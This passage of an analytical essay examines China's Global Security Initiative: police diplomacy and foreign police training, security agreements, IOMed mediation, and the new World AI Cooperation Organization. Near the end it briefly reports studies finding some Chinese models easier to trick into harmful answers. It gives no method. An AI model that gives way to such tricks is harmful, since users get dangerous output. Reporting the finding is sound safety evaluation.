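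China's six commitments also omit the right to choose allies, though they protect a country's choice of "social systems and development paths". That omission could matter a good deal to China's neighbours. When Beijing objected to the American missile defence system in South Korea in 2017, it relied on boycotts. It could now also cite a principle that more than 100 governments have praised. Seoul could use the same reasoning to object to Chinese missiles within range of Korea, but the concept paper has no procedure for deciding whose concerns are legitimate.

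The ministry then lists 20 priorities for cooperation. Several would support work that the UN or regional organizations already do, such as peacekeeping and counter-terrorism in Africa. Others cover subjects such as nuclear arms control, biosecurity, food supplies and outer space. None commits China to defend another country. The more concrete proposals include a global system for training police from developing countries. In the concept paper, the ministry also offers 5,000 training places in security work over five years.

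### Domestic security as foreign policy

The emphasis on police comes from the "comprehensive national security concept", a domestic doctrine that Xi introduced in 2014. It treats "political security", which in practice means the safety of Party rule, as the foundation of national security, and international security as a support. *A New World Cop on the Beat?* (Greitens, Kardon and Waltz, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, reports that Chinese scholars often describe the GSI as the external side of this doctrine. Scholars don't necessarily speak for the leadership, but the government made the same connection in a 2025 white paper on national security.

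At a summit in May 2023, Xi urged five Central Asian presidents to act on the GSI and to resist outside attempts to instigate "color revolutions", the Party's term for popular uprisings that it believes foreigners organize. He also offered to help strengthen their police and defence forces. This is good evidence for the regime-protection reading, because Xi himself connected the initiative to keeping existing governments in power.

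### Counting China's police diplomacy

To measure how much of this diplomacy takes place, Greitens and colleagues used official announcements and press reports to compile a list of meetings with foreign counterparts between 2022 and 2025. They included meetings held by the heads of the Ministry of Public Security (police), the Ministry of State Security (intelligence) and the Party commission that oversees both. For the police ministry, they also included meetings held by vice-ministers and assistant ministers. They left out the armed forces, the coast guard and the paramilitary People's Armed Police.

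Researchers counted 321 interactions at 227 events. These included 201 bilateral meetings with officials from 69 countries, 70 of them held alongside larger gatherings. Southeast Asia accounted for the largest share of the bilateral meetings, at 27.4%, followed by Africa. In 2023 the minister of public security, Wang Xiaohong, met senior foreign counterparts at least 40 times, while the Chinese military held or hosted about 25 senior visits.

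China evidently prefers to conduct police diplomacy with governments like its own, but it also works with others. Many of its most frequent partners were autocracies, notably Russia and Vietnam. The head of the Party commission mostly met officials from ideologically similar governments. The police ministry dealt with a wider range of governments, including the United States, with which it often discussed fentanyl. Two of the minister of state security's six recorded meetings were with the director of the CIA.

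The data are weaker evidence about the GSI's effect. The pandemic had stopped nearly all such meetings before 2022, so they would probably have increased once China reopened, even without the initiative. Meetings also show where officials spend their time but not what they agree in private. And the study did not measure arrests, torture or the policing of protests in partner countries, so it cannot establish whether Chinese cooperation made any of them more repressive. That would require comparing how partner countries changed after cooperation began with how similar countries without it changed over the same period.

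### What foreign police learn

*China's Foreign Police Training* (Greitens, Kardon and Waltz, 2025) documents 863 verified training events between 2000 and 2025 for police and other internal security forces from 138 countries. A typical course lasts a few weeks at a Chinese police college and has 10 to 30 participants, often from a single country.

Chinese leaders have promised a lot of this training.

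| When | Who | Promise or claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Xi, to Interpol | 20,000 police from developing countries in five years |
| 2022 | Xi, to the Shanghai Cooperation Organization | 2,000 law enforcement personnel |
| 2023 | GSI concept paper | 5,000 places in five years, not only for police |
| September 2024 | Xi, to African leaders | 1,000 police |
| September 2024 | Wang Xiaohong | 2,700 trained in the past year, 3,000 promised for the next |
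| September 2026 | Legal Daily | Over 3,000 trained since the previous September's forum |

Greitens and colleagues could confirm only 12,024 trainees over the 25 years. Including courses that published no headcount, they estimate the total at just over 20,000, about as many as Xi had promised to train in five years. They could verify only about a third of the 2,700 trainees that Wang Xiaohong claimed.

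Police colleges may have missed their targets, but they may also have run courses without publicising them. In 2022 an instructor at the Xinjiang Police College wrote that some of the teaching was sensitive and recommended confidentiality rules to stop "anti-China forces" from exploiting it. The latest official figure of 3,000 trainees is plausible. Legal Daily's *黄海之滨再启新程 共塑全球公共安全* (2026) reports that they attended more than 150 courses, or about 20 trainees per course, which is close to the usual class size. However, the Chinese wording counts attendances, so an officer who took two courses would be counted twice.

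China's training of foreign police grew mostly before the GSI. Greitens and colleagues document 14 training events in 2010, 138 in 2019, and far fewer a year since the pandemic. Unless secrecy explains the whole drop, China has trained fewer foreign police since launching the initiative than it did before.

The researchers sorted the courses by subject.

| Subject | Courses | Examples |
|---|---|---|
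| General capacity building | 246 | Courses for senior officers |
| Crime | 172 | Drugs, online fraud |
| Tactics and skills | 132 | Forensics, hand-to-hand combat |
| Counter-terrorism | 77 | Bomb disposal, grassroots monitoring |
| Security and protection | 65 | Pipelines, large events, camera networks |
| Borders and immigration | 57 | Detecting forged documents |
| Public order and regime security | 53 | Riot control, guarding leaders |
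| International cooperation | 41 | Extradition, liaison with Chinese police |

Only about 6% of the courses fall under public order and regime security, which also covers disasters and epidemics, but some of the most troubling cases are in other categories. Cuba's Black Berets, an interior ministry force notorious for suppressing dissent, learned sniper shooting and riot control in training classed as tactics. Pakistani police studied China's "preventive counter-terrorism struggle in Xinjiang" in training classed as counter-terrorism. In the Central African Republic, Chinese instructors trained hundreds of members of the presidential guard, which the Russian mercenary company Wagner also trained.

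Much of the rest would be ordinary in any country. More than half of the crime courses cover drug cases, and police in poor countries need to know how to analyse DNA. Greitens and colleagues conclude that the effects on recipient countries are "largely unknown". A crowd-control course could teach officers to disperse a protest without shooting anyone, or it could just help them disperse it faster.

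China's influence may be deepest in very small states. In 2025 Chinese police spent 190 days in Solomon Islands, a Pacific country with no army, where they visited over 70 communities and 20 schools. They promoted the "Fengqiao experience", a Mao-era method in which residents help the authorities watch for trouble in their own neighbourhood. An early draft of a security pact between the two countries, leaked in 2022, would have let China send police and armed forces at the islands' request.

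### Agreements, a forum and a new alliance

Formal agreements between interior ministries also predate the initiative. *China's Police and Security Cooperation Agreements* (Zhuang, Greitens and Waltz, 2026) counts at least 205 that China's police ministry has signed since 2006, with 74 countries and Taiwan. The most frequent partners are Vietnam, Cambodia, Myanmar and Russia, and the United States comes fifth. The number signed each year peaked in 2010, and the subjects have changed little in 20 years. Since April 2022 the ministry has signed agreements with five new countries (Burundi, Greece, Hungary, Mexico and Rwanda) and 13 earlier partners, including Iran.

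The forum at Lianyungang, a port in eastern China, has changed more. The police ministry started it in 2015 to protect a railway corridor of the Belt and Road, and 12 countries from Europe and Asia took part. It did not meet in 2019 or 2021. In 2022 the ministry revived it as part of the GSI, gave it a global name, and put a nominally non-governmental association in charge of organizing it. *全球公共安全合作论坛（连云港）2026年大会凝聚治理合力* (Li and Zhu, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the organizers were inviting over 2,100 people from 139 countries, regions and international organizations, and were about to publish an index that ranks countries on public safety.

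Smaller meetings around the forum produce policy plans and proposed standards. If foreign police forces adopted the standards, China would be setting rules in one area, as the order reading predicts. But the organizers do not disclose who signs these documents or what they contain, so outsiders cannot check whether anyone follows them.

The forum's most substantial product so far is an alliance against telephone and online fraud. Representatives of 46 founding and 34 observer countries attended its launch on 10 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *China-initiated international alliance to combat telecom, cyber fraud established* (2026). The founders include Russia, Vietnam, Kenya and Pakistan. China has obvious practical reasons to want the alliance, apart from any theory about world order, because criminal gangs in Myanmar and Cambodia have defrauded large numbers of Chinese people. Legal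 Daily reports that Cambodia has sent back more than 10,000 suspects, and that Chinese, American and Emirati police jointly broke up nine fraud operations in 2026.

Wang Xiaohong's private meetings at the same forum covered politics as well as crime. Dong and Zhu (2026) report in *全球公共安全合作论坛（连云港）2026年大会举行 王小洪出席并致辞* that he offered to work with Vietnam to safeguard "political security" and firmly backed Myanmar's efforts to maintain domestic stability. Myanmar's minister promised in return to protect Chinese people and projects. Myanmar's government came out of a military coup and was fighting a civil war, so "domestic stability" there includes defeating its opponents.

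Greitens and colleagues argue that the GSI is more than "old wine in new bottles", because China has added regular meetings of police ministers with Central Asia, East Africa and the Pacific. They are half right, because the meetings and the fraud alliance are new, but the courses and agreements already existed, which fits the reading of the GSI as branding. In May 2022 Micronesia and Fiji led Pacific governments in rejecting a regional pact that included police training. China began the Pacific police meetings separately that November, and two years later Fiji was co-chairing them.

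### Selling the equipment

China also uses the forum to sell police technology. In 2024 the police ministry invited 45 Chinese companies to exhibit surveillance, forensic and other equipment there. More than 80 countries had adopted Chinese "safe city" or surveillance systems before the pandemic, according to Greitens and colleagues. A safe city system combines cameras, facial recognition and police databases so officers can monitor an urban area in real time. Chinese police colleges teach foreign officers to use such systems, and staff from the telecoms company ZTE have lectured at seminars for officials from developing countries.

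Greitens thinks these displays help Beijing "normalise" its surveillance state as a public good, according to the Strauss Center's *China Sells Its 'Peaceful China' Security Strategy to the World* (2025). There is also real demand for Chinese police technology. Foreign guests at the 2026 forum praised it in Global Times' *Foreign officials highlight China's growing role in global public security cooperation* (2026), though guests tend to be polite when speaking to their host's newspaper. A city that buys a whole system will need its supplier for repairs and upgrades for years, which gives China some leverage, whether or not Beijing planned it.

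### Mediation in Hong Kong

The International Organization for Mediation (IOMed) in Hong Kong gives the GSI's call for dialogue a permanent institution. It mediates disputes between governments, as well as commercial disputes between a government and a foreign company. By its first anniversary in October 2026, 48 states had signed or acceded to its founding treaty and 18 of them were full parties, according to Xinhua's *Hong Kong-based IOMed marks 1st anniversary* (2026). The list in IOMed's *Basic Documents* has 19 full parties, including Cuba, Kenya, Myanmar, Pakistan, Serbia and Venezuela.

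Members risk very little by joining, because the *Convention on the Establishment of the International Organization for Mediation* does not require them to submit any dispute. If two states bring a dispute that involves a third, the mediators also need the third state's consent, according to IOMed's *Scope of Cases*. For example, China and Vietnam could not use IOMed to divide waters that the Philippines also claims unless the Philippines agreed.

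The International Court of Justice also needs consent from both sides, so China's caution is not unusual. But the court's judgments are binding, unlike a mediator's proposals, so China cannot lose a case at IOMed as it lost the 2016 arbitration brought by the Philippines.

IOMed has had some success. *Hong Kong-based mediation body adds at least 1 more successful case* (Lin, 2026) reports another settlement that July. Xinhua's anniversary figures include 2,500 visitors and outreach trips to 15 countries, but not the number of disputes settled. The organization modestly fits the reform reading because it offers a new service that poor countries can use, but it places no new limit on China.

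### The Saudi-Iranian agreement

China's best-known mediation predates IOMed. On 10 March 2023, in Beijing, Saudi Arabia and Iran agreed to restore the diplomatic relations that Riyadh had cut in 2016. Iraq and Oman had hosted earlier rounds of talks. China hosted the last round and, as a major buyer of both countries' oil, had the standing to bring them together. Its contribution was real, but smaller than it would have been if the two governments had not already wanted an agreement.

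Beijing credited the GSI with both the Saudi-Iranian agreement and a "wave of reconciliation" across the region, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Tugendhat's objection that the initiative had never mentioned such a goal is slightly unfair. The concept paper, published 17 days before the agreement, supported Middle Eastern countries' efforts to improve their relations and called for a dialogue platform in the Gulf. But it did not specifically call for Saudi Arabia and Iran to reconcile, and their talks had begun before the GSI existed.

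China did not promise to punish either side for breaking the agreement. Saudi Arabia still gets most of its weapons from the United States, so China has hardly replaced the United States as its protector. The agreement brought China prestige with little commitment, which Beijing would have welcomed under any of the four readings.

### When Iran and Venezuela came under attack

The GSI faced a harder test in June 2025, when Israel bombed Iran and the United States struck three Iranian nuclear sites. Iran belonged to the Shanghai Cooperation Organization and sold most of its exported oil to China. Beijing condemned the attacks and, with Russia and Pakistan, proposed a Security Council resolution calling for a ceasefire, but it sent no forces. China also stayed out of the longer war that the United States and Israel fought against Iran in 2026.

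In January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Venezuela had borrowed heavily from China and bought Chinese surveillance systems. Beijing condemned the operation but did nothing to reverse it. China may have helped either government less visibly, for example with intelligence or weapons components, but neither could rely on China to fight.

China helps friendly governments against unrest but doesn't promise to defend them against invasion, which is close to what the regime-protection reading predicts. When protesters topple a friendly ruler, it hurts China's projects in the country and may encourage people in China who would like to do the same. Training a palace guard costs little and carries almost no risk of war. Defending Maduro would have meant fighting the United States, which would have endangered the Party far more than losing him did.

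The order reading does slightly worse. States have more reason to defer to a power that will protect them, and two of China's partners, Iran and Venezuela, had just learned that China wouldn't. But the more careful versions of this reading never included security guarantees. If someone gave the order reading a 25% chance, and thought Chinese military help for either country was 15% likely on that reading and 2% likely on the others, the absence of such help should lower the 25% only to about 22%.

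Another explanation is that China would have defended them if it could. It has one acknowledged overseas military base, in Djibouti, and could not win a war in the Caribbean. On this view, China's aims cannot be inferred from its restraint, and police training is the kind of security it can already export. Greitens and colleagues similarly write that the United States has the advantage in defending countries from external attack and China in protecting regimes. Hungary, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates accept security help from both.

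Limited capacity surely explains part of the restraint, especially in Venezuela. But China has other ways of pressing Washington. In 2025, during their dispute over tariffs and technology controls, it restricted exports of rare earths, which American industry badly needs. There is no public sign that it threatened to do so for Iran or Maduro. Distance also can't explain why China did not defend Cambodia, one of its closest partners, when Cambodia and Thailand fought over their border in 2025. The fighting was well within reach of Chinese forces, but China only urged the two sides to talk. This is an imperfect test, because Thailand is a friend of China too.

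China does help some partners prepare for war. In May 2025, for example, Pakistan flew Chinese-made fighters against India. But China leaves the fighting to the countries it arms. If it does so only because it lacks the capacity to intervene, that should change as its navy grows. The capacity explanation will be much harder to defend if China acquires more bases and carriers and still lets friendly governments fall to foreign armies.

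## The slogan applied to artificial intelligence

Most of the policing courses and agreements predate the initiative that now covers them. In artificial intelligence, China published its principles first, in October 2023, and founded an organization based on them nearly three years later. AI is therefore a better test of whether the slogan leads to anything new, although some of the AI activity also came before the label.

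### From principles to an organization

Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road forum in Beijing. In the text that China (2025) later submitted to a UN commission on science and technology, the government says AI governance affects the fate of all mankind and names the community of common destiny as a goal. It also reuses the Global Security Initiative's formula for security.

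The initiative says that a country supplying AI abroad should respect the buyer's sovereignty and laws, and that nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another state's affairs. It says governments should test AI systems according to their risk and keep them under human control. It also says that every country has an equal right to develop AI, whatever its size or social system, and that none should form exclusive groups or use monopolies and sanctions to hold others back. It supports discussions at the UN about an international body to govern AI.

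Most governments could accept the provisions on testing and human control. The passage about exclusive groups and sanctions is plainly aimed at the United States, which had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and tightened the rules the same week Xi spoke.

Two smaller programmes followed. India's World describes the first, a 2024 capacity-building plan, as an effort to equip developing countries with AI infrastructure and technical expertise. The second, the AI Plus International Cooperation Initiative, takes its name from a domestic policy of using AI throughout the economy.

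Premier Li Qiang proposed a permanent organization for global cooperation on AI at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). He presented it alongside a thirteen-point action plan (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

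The agreement uses much of the slogan's vocabulary. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), WAICO upholds "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits" and a "people-centered principle", both stock phrases of the white papers. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* adds that WAICO respects civilizational diversity, the theme of the Global Civilization Initiative.

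### Votes, money and headquarters

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, reviews the WAICO agreement article by article. WAICO deals only with civilian AI. It is meant to make AI available to more countries, expand cooperation, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and address AI's risks. Its functions include training, matching members that need AI with members that can supply it, and coordinating members' strategies, rules and technical standards. None of these functions allows WAICO to compel its members to do anything.

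WAICO has two organs, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council holds a plenary session every year and elects its own chair, with "due regard to equitable geographical distribution". It can meet only if two-thirds of the members attend. Members first try to reach consensus, and if every effort fails, a proposal passes if two-thirds of those present and voting support it.

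This arrangement gives China no veto. The table shows how many votes a decision would need at different membership sizes if no one present abstains.

| Members | Quorum | Votes to pass with a bare quorum | Votes to pass with full attendance | Votes to block with full attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

Magliveras gives lower figures: 13 votes with 29 members and one vote with three. But two-thirds of 20 is more than 13, and one vote out of two would be enough only if the other member abstained.

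China would need 12 allies to block a proposal if all 38 members attended a meeting. If few attended, 18 governments could overrule it. China has much more formal power in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where votes depend largely on members' financial stakes. Its share of about a quarter of the votes lets it block the most important decisions.

The reform reading predicted an AI body in which China could lose a vote, and on paper WAICO is such a body. The prediction was easy to satisfy, because losing a vote there would have little effect on China unless the Council can bind members. Magliveras suggests that WAICO could produce legally binding principles without a new treaty. If it adopted such principles despite China's vote against them, and China complied, the reform reading would have much better evidence than it has now.

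The rules on money leave more room for influence. Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. That scale sorts countries into ten classes, with an extra one for the poorest. The Council may also accept money from governments, companies and individuals, provided it does not distort WAICO's purposes. WAICO can also earn revenue from joint projects. A Chinese company could pay for a course that teaches foreign officials to use its models. The Council would have to approve the gift, but a government that wants the training has little reason to object.

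China will also be the host. Magliveras mentions no extra vote or reserved post for it, but a host can exert influence without either, for example by deciding who may enter the country. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, who was due to address the General Assembly in New York, and the Assembly had to move its debate to Geneva. The choice of who runs the Secretariat may matter more, because its staff will prepare the papers on which the Council votes. WAICO had not settled its leadership when SESEC wrote.

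Xi announced WAICO's creation in July, but the agreement takes effect only after three states have ratified it. China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that China had been the first to ratify and was working to get the organization running. Most of the 38 "founding members" he counted had therefore signed the agreement but not yet ratified it.

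Magliveras worries about the low threshold. If only three states ratified, two of them could meet and decide everything, which would defeat the purpose of an international organization. Members can also leave with a year's written notice, though they still owe any unpaid contributions.

### Who joined and who stayed away

Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). A thirty-eighth country had joined by 19 August, according to Stanciuc's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). The table uses SESEC's list of the first 37.

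| Region | Signed by 31 July 2026 | Notable absentees at that date |
|---|---|---|
| Asia and the Middle East | Brunei, Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam | India, Japan, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Zambia | Egypt, Morocco, Nigeria |
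| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Argentina, Chile, Mexico |
| Europe and North America | Belarus, Georgia, Russia, Serbia | The United States, Canada, Britain, every EU member |

SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that these 37 countries have nearly half of the world's land and people. More than a third of those people live in China. The conference that opened the day after the signing drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organizations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Many governments therefore came to Shanghai without signing. Thailand's prime minister even spoke at the opening.

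India's World observes that no country closely aligned with the West was among the founders, and expects none to join. But Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Vietnam all signed up to WAICO, though none of these large states was a founder of the Group of Friends of Global Governance, another part of China's programme. The Group requires little of its members beyond praise, while WAICO will charge dues. The five states may be more willing to pay for AI training and technology than for joint statements.

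Iran and Venezuela also signed, in the same year that American forces attacked both countries and China stayed out of the fighting. This slightly weakens the argument that governments will not align themselves with a power that won't defend them, though they gave up almost nothing by signing.

Some observers see WAICO as an offshoot of BRICS, the group of large emerging economies, which issued its own statement on AI governance in 2025. However, BRICS members India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates were not among the 37.

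Members can also belong to Western-led arrangements. In September 2024, Georgia signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, which ties the use of AI to human rights and democracy, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. It signed the WAICO agreement less than two years later. The database lists only the European Union as having ratified the convention, in May 2026, so Georgia is not yet bound by either text.

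Serbia gave practical reasons for joining WAICO. In Tanjug's *Serbia becomes WAICO founding member* (2026), the government cites shared knowledge and joint research projects but does not mention world order. Veronika Blablová, one of three expert contributors to CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), likewise thinks the main attraction is access to AI. She adds that Washington has changed its rules on foreign access to American models so quickly that China may look like the steadier supplier.

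### What Xi promised in July

Xi made three offers at the conference, listed in Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026). China would provide developing countries with 5,000 places in AI courses and seminars over five years. It would set up AI application centres with six groupings of states: BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, the African Union, the Arab League, and the main regional bodies of Southeast Asia and of Latin America and the Caribbean. It would also give 30 countries the use of MAZU, an AI system that warns of dangerous weather.

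Neither the training offer nor the weather system needs a new organization. The training offer is small, at 1,000 places a year compared with roughly 40,000 for all of China's training by Wang Yi's count. The weather system could be worth more to its users, because a few hours' warning of a flood can save many lives.

We can learn more about China's aims from its choice of regional partners. Xi offered centres to whole groupings, each of which includes countries that had not signed the WAICO agreement by the end of July. Singapore could use the Southeast Asian centre, Saudi Arabia the Arab one, and India either of two. If the order reading were right, we would expect China to require alignment in exchange for access, but the offers as announced do not require it. However, a government that wants customers would also offer access to everyone.

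China has shown little sign of delivering on its pledges yet. Guo's statement in November, almost four months after the speech, promised practical cooperation with developing countries but announced no finished centre or completed course. Blablová calls WAICO an "institutionalized container" for things China was already doing with individual countries, and notes that its vagueness fits the way Beijing has announced initiatives in recent years. This is the branding reading, which explains the pledges fairly well but the treaty less well, since a government that wanted only a label would have little need for a council, a budget and an act of its legislature.

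WAICO might help Chinese companies more than the pledges suggest. China would do most of the supplying when WAICO matches supply and demand among members, because most of them, as SESEC points out, have limited technical capabilities. The same imbalance affects standards. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, the regional communications body for Russia and its neighbours, lists harmonizing technical standards first among WAICO's main functions. Each member would have an equal vote on a standard, but drafting one takes engineers who know how the systems work, and China has far more of them than Laos or Togo. If members adopted standards written around Chinese products, buying from anyone else would become more expensive.

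Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, describes this kind of influence in the same CEIAS collection. An organization that trains officials and coordinates research can gradually shape what governments regard as normal practice, even if it never replaces an existing institution. Some of the wording has already spread. In Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, leaders agree to coordinate "development strategies, governance rules, and technical standards", almost exactly the list Xi used in Shanghai. But repeating a list is easy, and it is too early to know whether anyone will change a rule because of it.

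Blablová expects Chinese norms to spread through technology more than through documents. Chinese companies release many open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission or servers. Xinhua reports more than 10 billion downloads, though one user or automated system can account for many of them. Alicia García Herrero, an economist who also contributed to the collection, thinks Beijing wants such models to become the global default, especially in countries where price matters more than top performance. She sees a commercial weakness in the plan, because companies can't charge much for models they give away.

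Open-weight models are poorly suited to enforcing loyalty. Once a ministry in Nairobi has a model on its own computers, the developer cannot switch it off after a diplomatic quarrel. Kenya would still depend on China for the next version and perhaps for fixes, but it would have more freedom than a customer of a closed service.

### What digital sovereignty permits

On 23 July 2026, a week after the signing, China published a position paper on cyber governance and presented it to a new UN forum on the security of information technology. The paper's main principle is "digital sovereignty". According to the passage Stanciuc quotes, countries "have the right to independently choose their paths of digital intelligent technology development". The 2023 initiative already called for suppliers to respect their customers' sovereignty, and Stanciuc notes that the idea now has an institution to support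 it.

In foreign relations, the principle means that no government should dictate which chips, models or suppliers another country uses. Many countries have good reason to want this. A health service that runs on a foreign company's AI would struggle to operate if that company's government ordered the company to cut off access. European officials also talk about digital sovereignty, usually when they want to depend less on American technology companies.

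The principle lets each government decide what AI may say and whom it may watch within its own borders. Since 2023, for example, China has required companies that offer chatbots to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and keep out content that the authorities consider subversive. Another government could copy these rules, make chatbots refuse questions about an opposition leader, and order companies to tell the police who had asked. If foreigners protested, it could reply that it was following its own path.

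Caster calls the result a model "functionally unencumbered by international human rights law". This goes further than the quoted sentence, because a right to choose its own technology does not release a state from the treaties it has signed. His reading is more convincing alongside China's other texts, which give individuals no way to challenge their own government. An EU resident who objects to a government's use of facial recognition can go to court and may win. Beijing has proposed no comparable protection, so citizens of a country that follows the Chinese model would have to rely on their government's restraint.

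This is close to the regime-protection reading's prediction that norms would let each state control AI within its borders. The same principle should also protect countries that reject Chinese AI, but Beijing is less consistent about applying it to them. When Australia and others banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from government devices in 2025, they were choosing their own path in the ordinary sense of the phrase. Beijing complained that they were stretching national security too far. Xi repeated the complaint in general terms in Shanghai, calling on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI".

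He probably had American chip controls in mind, which prevent others from buying a product, whereas the Australian ban was a refusal to buy one. China's case for digital sovereignty would be more persuasive if it accepted such refusals without complaint. Punishing them would support the order reading, since Party rule is not at stake.

### WAICO beside the UN's own bodies

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing and spoke at the conference. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative and saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan thought that WAICO could become a leading institution in the field. Guterres's welcome is useful to Beijing, but he also said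 that "Every nation needs a seat at the table", and about four-fifths of the UN's members do not belong to WAICO.

The UN has its own AI bodies. In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325, which set the terms for a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The dialogue first took place in July 2026, the same month WAICO's founders signed.

| | UN scientific panel | UN Global Dialogue | WAICO |
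|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts, each in a personal capacity | All UN members, with companies, researchers and civil society | Member states, with other states and intergovernmental organizations as possible observers |
| Main work | A yearly summary of the evidence that does not prescribe policy | Discussion of how to govern AI | Training, projects, and coordination of rules and standards |
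| Permanent base | None of its own | None, with the first meetings in Geneva and New York | Shanghai |
| Power over governments | None | None | None among its listed functions |

Critics object that China is building a parallel institution under its own leadership. Chinese officials reply that WAICO is a "useful supplement" to the UN, which they still call the "main channel" for AI governance, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*. The agreement partly supports this claim, because one of the functions it gives WAICO is to promote convergence with the UN process.

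The objection is weak if it is only about working outside the UN. The OECD has had AI principles since 2019, and the Council of Europe wrote its AI convention without asking the General Assembly. Magliveras, who calls the UN's discussions "meaningless", thinks the UN left a gap that somebody was bound to fill. None of the UN's work on AI so far can produce binding rules, and nobody there is discussing a treaty to regulate the technology.

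Caster makes a stronger version of the objection, about who gets to speak. He says China prefers UN processes run by governments to those that also include companies and civil society groups, such as the Internet Governance Forum. WAICO follows this preference. Its Council may admit states and intergovernmental organizations as observers, but SESEC's account mentions no such role for human rights groups. Companies can at least offer money. If an AI system wrongly identified someone as a criminal, that person would have to hope that a government raised the matter.

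WAICO could also affect the UN from outside. Magliveras asks how the UN could leave WAICO out of the Global Dialogue if it produced working rules, or how the scientific panel could ignore those rules if governments asked the panel to help draft a treaty. Blablová expects China to gain a "standing constituency" for its positions. Thirty-eight governments are about a fifth of the UN's membership, too few to pass a resolution but enough to make a Chinese proposal look like a shared one. But Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa have their own views on AI, and the voting rules would let them and others amend what China proposes.

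WAICO could also improve AI safety. Blablová cites studies that found some leading Chinese models easier to trick into giving harmful answers than comparable Western ones. People in many countries already use those models, so a WAICO standard that made developers test them more rigorously would help users even in countries that never join. It would also show that WAICO could impose requirements on Chinese companies.

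### The American letter

In response, according to Stanciuc, American officials were drafting a letter in August 2026 to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps. The letter was still a draft, so the countries may have received a milder version or none at all.

The United States understandably worries that American technology may leak to China if a government buys advanced American chips while its officials work closely with Chinese engineers. A letter could make governments think harder about that risk. But it would demand a lot of countries such as Kenya, Vietnam and Indonesia, which joined WAICO while keeping close ties with Washington. It would also strengthen Xi's claim that others form exclusive groups while China does not.

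So far that claim holds up for WAICO. Magliveras finds no membership criteria in the agreement, although the Council must approve applications, and Georgia's two signatures show that a country can join without renouncing its other commitments. This is weak evidence against the order reading, since we would expect a government using AI to collect allies to ask for some loyalty by now. The evidence is weak because China is still recruiting. Only one state had definitely ratified the agreement by early November, and members can leave with a year's notice, so WAICO is in a poor position to demand that they give up American technology.

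## What the record suggests about how Beijing would use a lead in AI

China has asked little of the countries that joined WAICO, but it also has little to offer that they could not get elsewhere. It would have more to offer if Chinese systems became clearly the best in the world. Whether or not Beijing ever gains such a lead, its conduct so far is one of the few sources of evidence about how it would use one.

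### How far behind China is

In December 2026 China was slightly behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched each leading open-weight model's score on an index of benchmarks. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor scored 368. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it grows daily until somebody releases a better open model. The research group Epoch AI uses a different index and finds an average gap of four months since January.

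These figures compare downloadable models with closed ones, which is only a rough way of comparing China with the United States. The leading labs may also have stronger models that they haven't released. Among downloadable models, the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed models, so Chinese companies lead by about three months. They have used that lead to win users, and Beijing has not attached political conditions to the downloads, though it would be hard to attach conditions to something that anyone can copy.

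### Who is worried, and why

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could make global totalitarianism possible and called for strict export controls on AI hardware and legal limits on AI surveillance. In passages quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he ranks China second in AI, considers it the country most likely to overtake the United States, and writes that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me." He has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because chip controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. His argument should be checked with that interest in mind, though the interest doesn't make it wrong.

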